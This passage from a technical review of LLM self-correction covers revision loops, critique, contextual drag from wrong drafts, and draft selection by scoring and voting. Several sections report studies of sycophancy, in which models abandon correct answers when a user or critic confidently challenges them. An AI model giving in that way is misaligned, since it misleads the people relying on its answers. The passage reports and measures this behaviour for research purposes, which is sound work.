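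These models had some ability to find their errors, since they changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones on this task, but they often failed to find the right replacement. In the puzzles of Tyen and colleagues, finding the error was harder than correcting it, so which step is harder depends on the task.

### Can a second look add anything?

Tao and colleagues explain their results with an argument from information theory. Let x be the question, Y the right answer and ŷ₁ the first draft. The model wrote the draft using only the question and what it had learned in training, so the draft can't contain any further information about Y. For a given model, therefore,

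H(Y | x, ŷ₁) = H(Y | x),

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the right answer. They conclude that a model can't reduce this uncertainty by rereading its own draft.

The equation is correct, but it describes an ideal reader who has already worked out everything the question implies. For example, the question "Is 8,633 prime?" determines its own answer, so H(Y | x) is zero before anyone writes a draft. A model can still guess "prime" on the first pass. If it then tries dividing by each prime up to 92, it will find that 8,633 is 89 × 97. This correction requires more computation but no outside information.

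Tao and colleagues measured the probability that the model gives the right answer, which more computation can raise. They acknowledge that their measure restates accuracy in other units, and they present the argument as a prediction to test. Their prompt asked for an answer and a comment of one or two sentences, which left little room for extra computation. This limit matters most for models such as GPT-4o, which work through problems in the text they write. But DeepSeek-R1 and the GPT-5 models, which can reason before they answer, didn't gain on the mathematical task either.

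A second pass can help if it does work the first pass left out, but often it doesn't. In RefineBench, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning became 69.7% shorter after the first turn. On one probability problem, the model tried several approaches and questioned its own steps in the first turn, but by the third it mostly confirmed that its existing solution was consistent. A model that checks its work while drafting has already made many of the corrections a separate round could have made.

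The argument from information is stronger when the question doesn't determine the answer. For example, a review's text doesn't determine how many stars its writer gave. In the meetings example, rereading won't reveal whether the developer counts back-to-back meetings as one busy stretch, unless the request specifies it.

### Gains without outside information

Models do sometimes improve their answers unaided. Lee and colleagues found that revision clearly improved Claude Sonnet 4's scores on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, although the model gained only 0.8 points on RefineBench. Law was an exception to the general pattern on RefineBench, with gains of 7.8 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

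Zhang's *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) reports a much broader test, covering 29 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) and 82 combinations of model and task. One round of unaided revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no questions about a passage, but in only 10 of 28 on school arithmetic and 9 of 26 on problems that ask whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. On the causal problems, a small DeepSeek model corrected 301 wrong answers and made 50 right ones wrong, which raised its accuracy by 11.2 points. The answers to these problems follow from the question but take some working out, so one would expect extra computation to help.

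The most striking gain in that study is less convincing. Revision raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on school arithmetic from 17.4% to 43.0%, but the same model scored 46.4% on harder competition problems in *Refining Over Resampling*. Its first answers were therefore probably held back by something other than mathematical ability, perhaps a length limit or an unreadable answer format. Even here, revision made 19.1% of the initially correct answers wrong.

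*Refining Over Resampling* reports large improvements from self-critique. The model writes eight drafts and takes each through four rounds of rewriting, critiquing and correcting the solution. The method then selects the most common final answer. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 29.4% with a vote among eight unrevised drafts and 58.0% with the full method. The stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 79.0% to 81.6%.

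The critique contributed little to the small model's gain. When the researchers removed it and kept the rewriting and correcting, Qwen2.5-1.5B still scored 55.6%. The full method also makes 104 model calls per problem, compared with eight for the simple vote. Some of the smaller differences, such as the rise from 65.0% to 67.5% mentioned earlier, amount to one problem in a set of 40.

Part of the jump may also come from answers becoming easier for the software to read. *The Calibration Floor* found that such format effects accounted for most of the apparent self-correction in models of up to 12 billion parameters, and all the models in *Refining Over Resampling* are smaller than that. *The Calibration Floor* also repeated one published protocol word for word and failed to reproduce the gain.

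In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had more success when the model reconsidered the task instead of criticising its answer. The model first writes a structured summary of the problem's type, quantities and constraints, then uses it to write a new answer. Across five sets of puzzles and mathematics problems, this raised GPT-4o's average from 34% to 51% and DeepSeek-R1's from 69% to 72%. An ordinary Self-Refine critique raised GPT-4o's average to 36% and lowered DeepSeek-R1's to 61%.

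In one of those puzzles, the player combines four numbers to make 24. DeepSeek-R1 solved 84.7% at first but only 52.0% after criticising its own answers, even though simple arithmetic is enough to check a solution. An easy check doesn't help if the model skips it during the critique. Developers could ask for the summaries before the first draft, which might bring the same benefit without a revision.

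### Training a model to correct itself

Most of these models had no special training in revising their own answers. SCoRe, a 2024 method from Google DeepMind, trains models to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The model writes an answer, then writes a second one with the first in view. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) describes two problems identified in the SCoRe work: example corrections may not match the mistakes the model currently makes, and a model can learn to avoid risk by changing almost nothing.

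Several later methods build on this idea. S²R trains checking and correcting as separate skills, and ReVISE trains a model to decide whether to stop or revise. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) concludes from this work that reinforcement learning makes self-correction usable, while imitating example corrections does not. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) applies two-turn training to writing programs that redraw a chart from a picture. Training the second draft first and then both drafts together worked best. The first drafts also improved, so better final answers after such training don't necessarily come from better revising.

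Other laboratories have had mixed results with SCoRe. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2025) retrained two models with it and tested them on ten tasks. Qwen3-8B's average rose from 60.9 to 64.0, but Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 55.9 to 48.2. Their own method, which trains a model to revise while it is still reasoning, raised Qwen2.5-7B's average to 61.7. Its reward compares the result with the model's usual answers and includes a small penalty for revisions that make no difference.

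Untrained Self-Refine also did fairly well in this comparison, bringing Qwen3-8B's average score to 65.0. The similarity score for the model's summaries rose from 36.3 to 50.2, but its accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 80.2% to 73.0%. When Han and colleagues let the model use the right answers to find its errors, the average reached 72.8.

Training for accuracy may leave a model unable to tell a good objection from a bad one. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) had other models challenge the answers of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B. When the answer was wrong and the challenge right, Qwen ended up with the right answer 84.1% of the time and Gemma 93.2%. When the answer was right and the challenge wrong, Qwen stayed right only 53.3% of the time and Gemma 25.1%. Models retrained with SCoRe gave up right answers about as often as the originals.

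Abbasloo and Cheng then trained the models on the models' own objections. The model answers, argues against its answer in a separate context, decides whether the objection is valid and answers again. The training penalises giving up a right answer as much as rejecting a valid objection. When strong outside models raised wrong challenges, the break rate (the share of right answers lost) was 25.3 percentage points lower for Qwen3-8B and 36.1 points lower for Gemma than with more ordinary training.

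### How newer models use outside feedback

Accurate criticism helps only if the model revising the draft can act on it. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that software can check, such as an exact word count, required words in set positions or a list of forbidden words. After each draft, the software reported every remaining violation, and the models could revise up to eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol met all the rules in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%. Qwen3.7 Plus did so in 69.0%, and the smallest model in 17.4%. These figures include first drafts that already followed the rules, so they don't measure the gain from revising.

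A model's size did not reliably predict how well it used the reports. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75.8%, while the much larger Qwen3 32B averaged 56.0%. Jiang and colleagues also gave different revisers the same first drafts with word-count targets, and Llama succeeded 42 to 77 percentage points more often than three other models of 9 to 14 billion parameters.

In real programming work, someone first has to write the tests. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of fixing reported bugs in open-source software between two agents. One reads the bug report and writes a test without seeing any proposed repair. The other revises the program until it passes the test, which this agent can't change. In one case, a repair checked an argument's type only if the argument was non-empty, so an empty list went unchecked. The test exposed this error, and the next version fixed it.

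The benefit depended on which model wrote the tests. A Qwen agent resolved 61.2% of the bugs without such tests, 57.3% with tests from the same Qwen model and 65.3% with tests from GPT-5.6. Running a test always produces a new fact about the program, but the behaviour the test expects comes from its writer's reading of the bug report. If that reading is wrong, the failure report pushes the reviser towards the wrong behaviour. Only 22.2% of Qwen's attempts produced a test that failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct repair.

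Training both Qwen agents raised the result to 72.6%. Most of that came from a better repairer, which resolved 68.3% without the tests. The tests and the extra revisions they prompted added the other 4.3 points.

### Which critic to use

Tests and tools should be the first choice wherever the task allows them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends another attempt only when an outside observation has changed the evidence, not just because the previous attempt failed. Here too, specific feedback works better than generic feedback. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) reports a small experiment with a coding agent that had settled on a wrong solution. Reports of the specific error helped the agent on one of two tasks, while generic or mismatched feedback on that task didn't. When a test failure gives too little detail, another tool can sometimes add it, such as a system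 described in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) that predicts which lines of a program are most likely to be at fault.

Tests written by a model need checking before they guide a revision. A developer can run them on a version known to be faulty and, if one exists, on a version known to work. The reviser shouldn't be able to edit them.

A stronger model is usually more useful as the author than as the critic. The Qwen agent resolved 65.3% of the bugs with GPT-5.6's tests, but GPT-5.6 resolved 81.5% on its own without them. Using the stronger model as a critic makes sense if it would cost too much to have it do all the work, or if many drafts can use the same advice, such as a test suite or one of Wan and colleagues' task summaries. One round is probably enough. When Tao, Friedland and colleagues paired GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, seeing the other model's answer helped only when that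 model was stronger, and only in the first round.

The reviser should also be allowed to reject the advice. Strong critics can be persuasive even when they are wrong, and the most persuasive challenger in Abbasloo and Cheng's study made Gemma abandon 83% of its correct answers. A critic weaker than the author should stick to general strategy, as the small trained critic does in *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), because detailed instructions could override the author's better decisions.

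A separate instance of the same model is a weaker critic than it looks, because it has the same training as the author and is likely to misread a request in the same way. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a critique doesn't become outside evidence just because it comes from another call. When Huang and colleagues had three copies of ChatGPT debate arithmetic problems, the debate reached 83.0% accuracy after nine responses, while a simple vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%. If a developer does use a second instance, it should see the request and the draft but not the author's reasoning, since a critic with the same context can inherit the same mistake. Special training can make such a critic much more useful, as with the proof-checking model behind DeepSeekMath-V2.

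When the only available critic is the model that wrote the draft, the default should be to keep the first draft. An exception is a task with a check that the model can carry out but hasn't yet, such as substituting a solution back into an equation or tracing a function on an unsorted list. The request should name that check and avoid hinting that the answer is wrong. Zhang tested five wordings of the request on yes-or-no questions with 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy, but the neutral wording lowered it least, and wordings that pushed for a change lowered it more.

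Most of the evidence on unaided revision comes from GPT-5.2 and older or smaller models, so a current model may do better. A developer can test this by running one round of revision on a few hundred tasks with known answers and counting the wrong answers it fixes separately from the right answers it breaks.

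## What earlier drafts do to later ones

A revision can turn out worse than a fresh attempt even when the critique is right. The reviser usually reads the old draft along with the critique, and a language model's output is influenced by everything in its context window, including work the critique has shown to be wrong. In the meetings example, the first draft joined each meeting to the one before it. A reviser that sees this code might respond to the failed tests by adding a special case for two meetings in the wrong order. A model that saw only the request and the failed tests would be freer to sort the list from the start.

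In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much wrong drafts in the prompt lower a model's scores. They gave 11 models problems from eight sets covering competition mathematics, science, general knowledge, code reasoning and the Game of 24. Each model solved the problems from scratch, then again with one or two wrong drafts in the prompt. The second time, the researchers told it to check each draft step by step, give a verdict and write a correct solution. The drafts came from the three open-weight models that did best on each set. The researchers kept only problems on which those three had given at least two right and two wrong answers, which left 13 of the 30 problems in the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The scores on those 13 include the following.

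| Model | From scratch (% right) | One wrong draft in view | Two wrong drafts in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.7 | 20.2 | 11.1 |

Every draft was wrong, so the score with one draft in view measures how often the model fixed it. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, fixed 18.8% of these drafts but solved 51.9% of the same problems from scratch. If a test had just rejected a draft, starting again would have been much better than revising it. GPT-5 lost about six points on each of the two 2025 contests in the study, but its scores on the 2024 contests barely changed.

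Part of GPT-OSS-20B's drop in score came from the instruction to check the draft. On problems from the 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament, the model scored 58.6% from scratch, 20.5% with a wrong draft and the instruction to check it, and 42.3% with a wrong draft and no such instruction. Removing the instruction therefore eliminated more than half of the drop, although the same instruction helped some other models.

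In a real revision loop, many drafts are correct, and seeing a correct draft generally raised accuracy. Even so, GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate as it repeatedly revised its own answers, while a majority vote among independent answers became more accurate.

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. After five turns containing the same wrong program, coding accuracy fell by 36% on average. This test was harsher than most revision loops because nobody told the models that the program was wrong. A correct program also reduced the variety of what they wrote next. On three of five problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote between 3 and 27 different programs in 50 tries when it started fresh, but the same program all 50 times when the conversation already contained a correct solution. This is fine if the developer wants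 that solution, but not if they are asking for alternatives.

### Why a warning isn't enough

The Game of 24 made it possible to measure how closely a new answer followed an old one. Each answer combines four numbers by arithmetic, so it can be drawn as a tree with the numbers at the leaves and the operations at the branching points. The tree edit distance between two answers is the smallest number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other, where each change relabels, adds or removes one node.

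Suppose the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the wrong draft is (1 + 2 × 3) × 4, which equals 28. Replacing 2 × 3 with 2 + 3 gives a right answer that is one change away. Another right answer, (4 + 2) × (3 + 1), groups the numbers differently and is several changes away.

Cheng and colleagues found that answers written with a wrong draft in view were closer to that draft than answers written from scratch. Closeness is not necessarily a problem, since the best correction may need only one change. But GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on these puzzles fell from 78.3% to 41.6% with the wrong draft in view, so many of its answers stayed close to the draft without correcting it.

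The researchers then told the models that the draft was wrong and warned them not to copy its answer. Accuracy was still well below the from-scratch level on most tasks, though not on general knowledge, and answers to the Game of 24 still resembled the draft. The warning rules out one answer, but it leaves the draft's steps in the context and includes no other approach.

Some models didn't do much better when they found the error themselves. When GPT-OSS-20B correctly judged the draft wrong, it still solved only 33.9% of the 2025 Harvard-MIT problems. In such cases, Nvidia's Nemotron models did about as well as they did from scratch, and sometimes better. This comparison makes all the models look better because it leaves out every case in which they missed the error.

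*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) separates the effect of a failed tool call's text from the effect of learning that the call failed. It tested six very small models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Once a failed call and its error message were in the context, the probability of choosing the same call from four options rose from 0.06 to 0.54. About 83% of this increase came from the text of the call, which raised the probability even when the record didn't mention whether the call had worked. Telling the models not to repeat the call made no useful difference. The text's effect weakened as the models got larger, so these figures shouldn't be applied to a current frontier model.

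### Exact feedback and inexact edits

Revisers can also mishandle feedback that gives the exact size of the error. In a study of checkable writing rules, Jiang and colleagues isolated single revisions by keeping each draft fixed and varying only the requested word count. Software correctly reported how many words to add or cut, and the researchers compared that number with the change the model made. They tested ten open-weight models on 24 texts and found the same patterns on 48 others.

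Gemma 2 9B's typical edit was close to the requested change in length. Qwen3 32B could cut too many words when asked to shorten a text and add too few when asked to lengthen it. Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change in length was zero for every request tested between cutting 10 words and adding 20.

Good individual edits didn't guarantee success over a whole run. Gemma met the length requirements within eight revisions in only 29.6% of cases, while Llama 3.1 8B met them in 79.4%. Edits that are right on average can still miss by a word or two, and these tasks required the model to hit an exact word count and keep certain words.

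Some models kept improving on word counts until late in the eight rounds, while most gains on the other rules came early. Depending on the type of rule, 79% to 90% of failed runs repeated an earlier draft exactly, and 49% to 71% ended with the same draft three times in a row. On length tasks, runs that had already repeated themselves by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed later, though this doesn't prove the repetition caused the failure.

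To test the influence of the history directly, Jiang and colleagues deleted the earlier drafts and reports from runs that had begun to repeat, but kept the current draft and its report.

| Model | Increase in next drafts that were new (points) | Increase in runs that finally succeeded (points) | Final success after deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.2 | 10.8 | 21.7 |
| GLM-4 9B | 49.2 | 5.0 | 8.3 |

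Deleting the history stopped many runs from repeating the same draft, but most still failed. On the other kinds of rules, deletion reduced repetition by as much as 36 points or increased it by as much as 61, depending on the model and task. Final success usually changed by only a few points. A repeated draft is a good reason to intervene, but deleting the history is a weak fix on its own.

### Giving up right answers

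Besides holding on to wrong drafts, a model can abandon a right one as soon as someone questions it. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) studied this in its FlipFlop experiment. Ten models answered questions from seven classification tasks, then received one of five challenges that contained no evidence about the answer. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 points.

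The drop in accuracy depended on the wording of the challenge. "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, and adding "I don't think so" in front of it lowered accuracy by 22.9. GPT-4 was about three times as likely to change a wrong answer (30.3%) as a right one (10.4%), but it still lost 6.4 points because 88% of its answers were right to begin with.

Those models are now old, and a count of changed answers mixes corrections with cases where the model gave in to the challenge. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) separated the two using about 760,000 replayed conversations across 11 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They ran each conversation with and without the challenge so they could subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. For six of the models, they also used arithmetic problems with known answers.

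On the arithmetic, when a user confidently stated the opposite answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points. It usually redid the calculation, and the new calculation was usually right. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, and mostly did so without writing out any new work. Nine of the 11 models ran with visible reasoning off or nearly off, and they might be steadier with it on. The difference between Sonnet and Haiku suggests that a developer could have the reviser rework a disputed step before it decides whether to accept the objection.

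A critique in a revision loop usually comes with an argument, which can be harder to resist than a bare challenge. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed seven models a coherent argument for a wrong option after the models had answered correctly. The models gave up between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers, with GPT-5.1 giving up 23.4%. Telling a model that it had written the argument in an earlier session raised the average share given up by 7.1 percentage points. In self-refinement the model does write the critique, so it may help to present the critique without naming its source.

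The same model can hold on to its first answer too long and give in to criticism too easily. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then gave it advice from a fictional second model with a stated accuracy. When the advice disagreed with its first answer, Gemma switched 39.2% of the time when the researchers showed it that answer and 85.0% when they hid it. Opposing advice also moved its confidence 2 to 2.6 times as far as the stated accuracy justified.

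Gemma wasn't simply copying its earlier answer. When the researchers replaced its answer on a very easy task with a wrong one, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time. Seeing an earlier answer makes the model less responsive to criticism, which helps when the critic is wrong and hurts when the critic is right. Huang and Zhang saw the same trade-off when they put a full written calculation in Claude Sonnet 4.6's earlier turn. A correct calculation helped the model keep the right answer when challenged. A calculation with an error made it somewhat more likely to keep the wrong answer, although this effect was less clear on a fresh set of problems.

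### What to carry into the next round

A loop can store every draft so that a scorer can return to any of them, but the reviser doesn't have to see them all. The developer has to decide whether the reviser sees the whole history, the latest draft, only the critique, a cleaned summary, or only the original request.

A fresh start, where the model sees none of the earlier draft, makes most sense when a reliable test has rejected the draft and the whole approach looks wrong. The new attempt needs a source of variety, such as random sampling or a different instruction, to avoid recreating the conditions that led to the failure. Gumaan's models always chose the most probable next piece of text, so deleting a failed call and trying again restored the conditions that had produced it, and the models repeated the failed call more than under any other method.

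*Why Retrying Fails* offers an estimate of the benefit. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) uses a mathematical model fitted to a set of real software bugs. An attempt succeeds 76.1% of the time in a clean context and 11.3% of the time after a failure that stays in view. With three attempts, the chance of at least one success is

clean restarts: 1 − (1 − 0.761)³ ≈ 98.6%

failures left in view: 1 − (1 − 0.761)(1 − 0.113)² ≈ 81.2%

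so clean restarts solve about 21% more tasks. The formula assumes that a restart has the same 76.1% chance on a bug that has already defeated the model. Such bugs are probably harder than average, which would make the real benefit smaller. In an experiment with agents that shared a budget of 60 calls, *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) found that a fresh context changed how runs failed without making more of them succeed.

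**Passing on only the critique** keeps the lessons from earlier rounds and removes the text that pulls the reviser back. For the meetings function, the next prompt would contain the request and the failed test, but none of the old code. Replacing a failed call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the unwanted pull in Gumaan's small models. The critique shouldn't quote long stretches of the draft, since that would put the same text back. It also has to make sense without the draft, unlike a comment such as "the second loop is wrong".

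Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning a wrong draft before the reviser saw it. The model either rewrote the draft to improve it, or planned a strategy without seeing the draft and then filtered the draft to keep only the steps that seemed correct and useful.

| Model and task | From scratch (% right) | Wrong draft, with checking | Wrong draft, no checking | Rewritten draft | Filtered draft |
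|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Harvard-MIT 2025 | 58.6 | 20.5 | 42.3 | 62.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, graduate science | 47.0 | 16.9 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 43.7 |
| Nemotron-32B, Harvard-MIT 2025 | 80.4 | 65.5 | 67.6 | 74.4 | 92.0 |
| Nemotron-32B, graduate science | 66.8 | 49.4 | 39.4 | 48.2 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, code reasoning | 75.8 | 54.9 | 54.0 | 65.4 | 62.9 |

The fairest baseline is a model given the wrong draft without being told to check it, because the cleaning methods also left out that instruction. Both methods beat this baseline in all five cases. But the only large gain over starting from scratch came when Nemotron-32B was given a filtered draft on mathematics. Cleaning also at least doubles the compute, and a developer could use the extra compute to generate another fresh draft instead.

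Giving the agent **the latest draft and its critique** suits work that is nearly right, such as a report with one wrong figure, or so long that starting again would throw away a lot of good material. The experiment with Gemma 3 suggests that including the draft also gives some protection against an unreliable critic. If the revision is unchanged or reverts to an earlier version, the developer can drop the draft and try again with only the critique.

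Self-Refine shows the reviser the whole history of earlier drafts, but a list of failures also gives the reviser more wrong text to follow. Jiang and colleagues found mixed results, so developers should test this choice on the model they use. Failed tool calls may be a special case, because the model often needs the record to decide what to do next. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) compared several ways of presenting such failures to 13 open models. When the software removed the failed exchange, Llama models often failed to stop and tell the user about an error that no further call could fix. Keeping the exchange and adding a note about the error in a new user message avoided this, although no method was best for every model.

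Training can reduce a bad draft's influence, but so far only partly. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it found an error in a draft. When the model was shown a wrong draft, its score on the 2024 Invitational problems rose from 17.5% to 40.6% with this training, still short of the 51.9% it reached from scratch. On the 2025 problems, its score rose only from 18.8% to 20.7%. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts. Nam and colleagues trained small models on conversations containing planted mistakes, which made them better at ignoring such mistakes but didn't reliably improve how they corrected their own answers over several turns.

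## Choosing among the drafts: how much selection adds

Even if revisions don't raise accuracy on average, a loop can still return better answers if it keeps its drafts and has some way of choosing among them. Suppose 60% of first drafts are right, and each revision fixes 15% of wrong drafts and breaks 10% of right ones. Out of 100 tasks, a round fixes 6 of the 40 wrong drafts and breaks 6 of the 60 right ones. Accuracy stays at 60% however many rounds the loop runs, so always returning the last draft is no more accurate than returning the first.

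But the 60 right drafts aren't on the same tasks in every round. A chain of four drafts contains no right one only if the first draft is wrong and three revisions in a row fail to fix it. This happens in

0.40 × 0.85³ ≈ 24.6%

of tasks, so the other 75.4% have at least one right draft. A perfect scorer, which picks a right draft whenever there is one, would raise accuracy by about 15 points.

Real scorers make mistakes. Suppose the scorer passes 80% of right drafts and 20% of wrong ones, and its errors on different drafts are independent. The loop returns a random draft from those that pass, or from all four if none do. It is right on about 69% of tasks, so selecting with this scorer gains roughly 9 of the 15 points.

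### Why four fresh drafts don't cover 97% of tasks

Four independent drafts with the same 60% chance of being right would seem to do much better than the chain. All four are wrong with probability 0.40⁴, which gives a coverage of

1 − 0.40⁴ ≈ 97.4%.

This assumes that every problem is equally hard. Suppose instead that the model solves half the problems 95% of the time and the other half 25% of the time. The average is still 60%, but four drafts now cover only 84.2% of the problems, because the extra attempts on easy problems are mostly wasted. If the model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, extra drafts add nothing.

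Real tasks can be close to that extreme. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to fix bugs and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. A single attempt succeeded 61.4% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, eight attempts would include at least one success on more than 99.9% of them, but they did so on only 76.2%. The researchers also had two other models make between 3 and 12 attempts at each of their training problems. On most of them, the models either succeeded every time or failed every time.

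The 75.4% for the revision chain is also optimistic, because the fix rate is likely to drop once the easy errors are gone. Both calculations are best read as upper limits. A developer can only measure the real coverage by grading every draft on tasks with known answers.

### When drafts are better or worse, not right or wrong

Reports, summaries and designs are rarely just right or wrong. Suppose each draft has a true quality on a scale of 0 to 100, and the scorer's number is that quality plus an error. Let s be the standard deviation of true quality among drafts for the same task, which measures how much the drafts differ. Let e be the standard deviation of the scorer's error. If quality and error both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and the errors are independent of quality and of each other, picking the highest-scoring of n drafts beats the average draft by

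m(n) × s² / √(s² + e²).

The factor m(n) is the expected value of the largest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four and 1.42 for eight. Scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²), so the top score is on average m(n) × √(s² + e²) above the mean. Differences in quality account for only s² / (s² + e²) of the variance in scores, so only that share of the average lead reflects higher quality. Multiplying the average lead by this share gives the formula.

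With a scorer of e = 5, selecting among four independent drafts with s = 10 gains about 9.2 points. If four revisions of one draft are more alike, with s = 5, the gain is about 3.6. Halving the differences between drafts cuts the gain by more than half because the scorer's errors are then larger relative to those differences.

Revisions are often alike. In Jiang and colleagues' writing tasks, some models produced the same draft several times in a row, and choosing among identical drafts can't improve the result. Land (2026) likewise found, in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, that iterative refinement made candidate solutions to visual puzzles less varied and lowered performance.

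The formula measures the gain over the average draft in the set, so it leaves out any improvement from revision. In this example, the chain would still beat the independent drafts if its average draft were more than 5.6 points better than theirs.

The scorer may also make more similar errors on similar drafts. If every draft in a chain opens with the same impressive but irrelevant paragraph, the scorer may overrate all of them by the same amount, which leaves their order unchanged. Only errors that differ between drafts affect the choice. If those errors had a standard deviation of 2.5 instead of 5, selecting among the four similar revisions would gain 4.6 points.

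### The winner's curse

A draft can get the highest score because it is good or because the scorer overrated it. Picking the highest score favours both good drafts and overrated ones, so the winning draft's score is too high on average, even if the scorer is accurate on a typical draft. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

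In the normal model, the winner's score overstates its true quality by m(n) × e² / √(s² + e²) on average. The table shows how far the winner's score and its true quality are above the average draft when e = 5.

| Drafts | Independent drafts (s = 10): lead in score | Lead in true quality | Similar revisions (s = 5): lead in score | Lead in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
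| 4 | 11.5 | 9.2 | 7.3 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 15.9 | 12.7 | 10.1 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 19.7 | 15.8 | 12.5 | 6.2 |

When the revisions are similar, half of the apparent improvement is scoring error. Each doubling of the number of drafts adds less than the one before. In this model, true quality always rises with more drafts, but other kinds of scoring error can make it fall when there are many.

The effect can be even larger when the scorer only passes or fails a draft. In the four-draft chain, the scorer that passes 80% of right drafts and 20% of wrong ones would pass 56% of first drafts. After selection, it has passed 88.5% of the drafts the loop returns. The pass rate rises by more than 32 points, while accuracy rises by only 9.

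The simplest correction is to grade the chosen draft again with a measure that wasn't used to choose it. The new measure has its own errors, but the draft wasn't chosen because those errors raised its score. The second grade is therefore a fair estimate of the draft's quality, and the choice of draft stays the same.

A developer can improve the choice by scoring each draft several times and averaging the scores. If the errors are independent, averaging k scores divides e by √k. With four scores per draft, the gain from the four similar revisions would rise from 3.6 to 4.6 points. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) found that the choice of proofs kept improving up to about 32 judgements per proof, then levelled off.

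Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that the scorer makes every time. Mahdavi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs for two hard Olympiad problems. All the proofs had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted 7 of them. Taking a majority vote among five judgements didn't fix this, and neither did showing GPT-5 a correct solution.

When correct proofs are rare, a judge that accepts 7 flawed proofs in 48, as GPT-5 did, makes selection unreliable. Suppose 1 candidate in 100 is correct and the judge always accepts it. At GPT-5's error rate, the judge would also accept about 14 of the 99 wrong ones, so a random choice among the accepted proofs would be correct only about 1 time in 15.

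### Voting

When drafts end in a short answer, such as a number, the loop can return the most common answer. This takes no scorer and no extra model calls. It doesn't work for most programs or essays, because two good ones almost never match word for word. It also fails whenever the most common answer is wrong. That can easily happen in a revision chain, where later drafts may repeat an answer just because the model saw it in an earlier draft, so four matching answers from one chain are weaker evidence than four from separate attempts.

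Land compared voting with a model that reads all the candidates. The test used ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule and gets two guesses at applying it to a new grid. The system used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 to produce up to 29 candidates for each grid, some from text, some from images and some from programs.

Choosing the two most common answers solved 120 of 167 test grids. The system solved 127 when GPT-5.2 instead read every candidate's reasoning and answer together and chose two, and the results of three such judgements were combined. Letting GPT-5.2 write its own answer solved one more grid, which no candidate had solved.

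On all seven grids that the judge solved and voting missed, only a minority of candidates had the right answer. On one of them, 12 candidates gave one wrong answer, 8 gave another, and only one was right. The judge found that the candidates agreed on the main rule and differed only in how to treat the edge of the grid, so it used its two guesses to cover both possibilities.

The judge still missed 17 of the 144 grids on which at least one candidate was right. In one puzzle, the examples show water flowing downwards, and the test grid adds walls that block it. Most candidates ignored the walls, and the judge agreed with them. The judge, GPT-5.2, had also written many of the candidates, so it was likely to share some of their misreadings.

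These figures come from a single run on puzzles that Land had used to tune the system, though the full system did almost as well on a hidden set. Judging made up only 13% of the total cost, even though each prompt contained 30,000 to 80,000 tokens. The candidates always appeared in the same order, and models can favour those near the start or end of a long prompt, so shuffling the candidates between judgements would be safer.

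### Scoring drafts one at a time or in pairs

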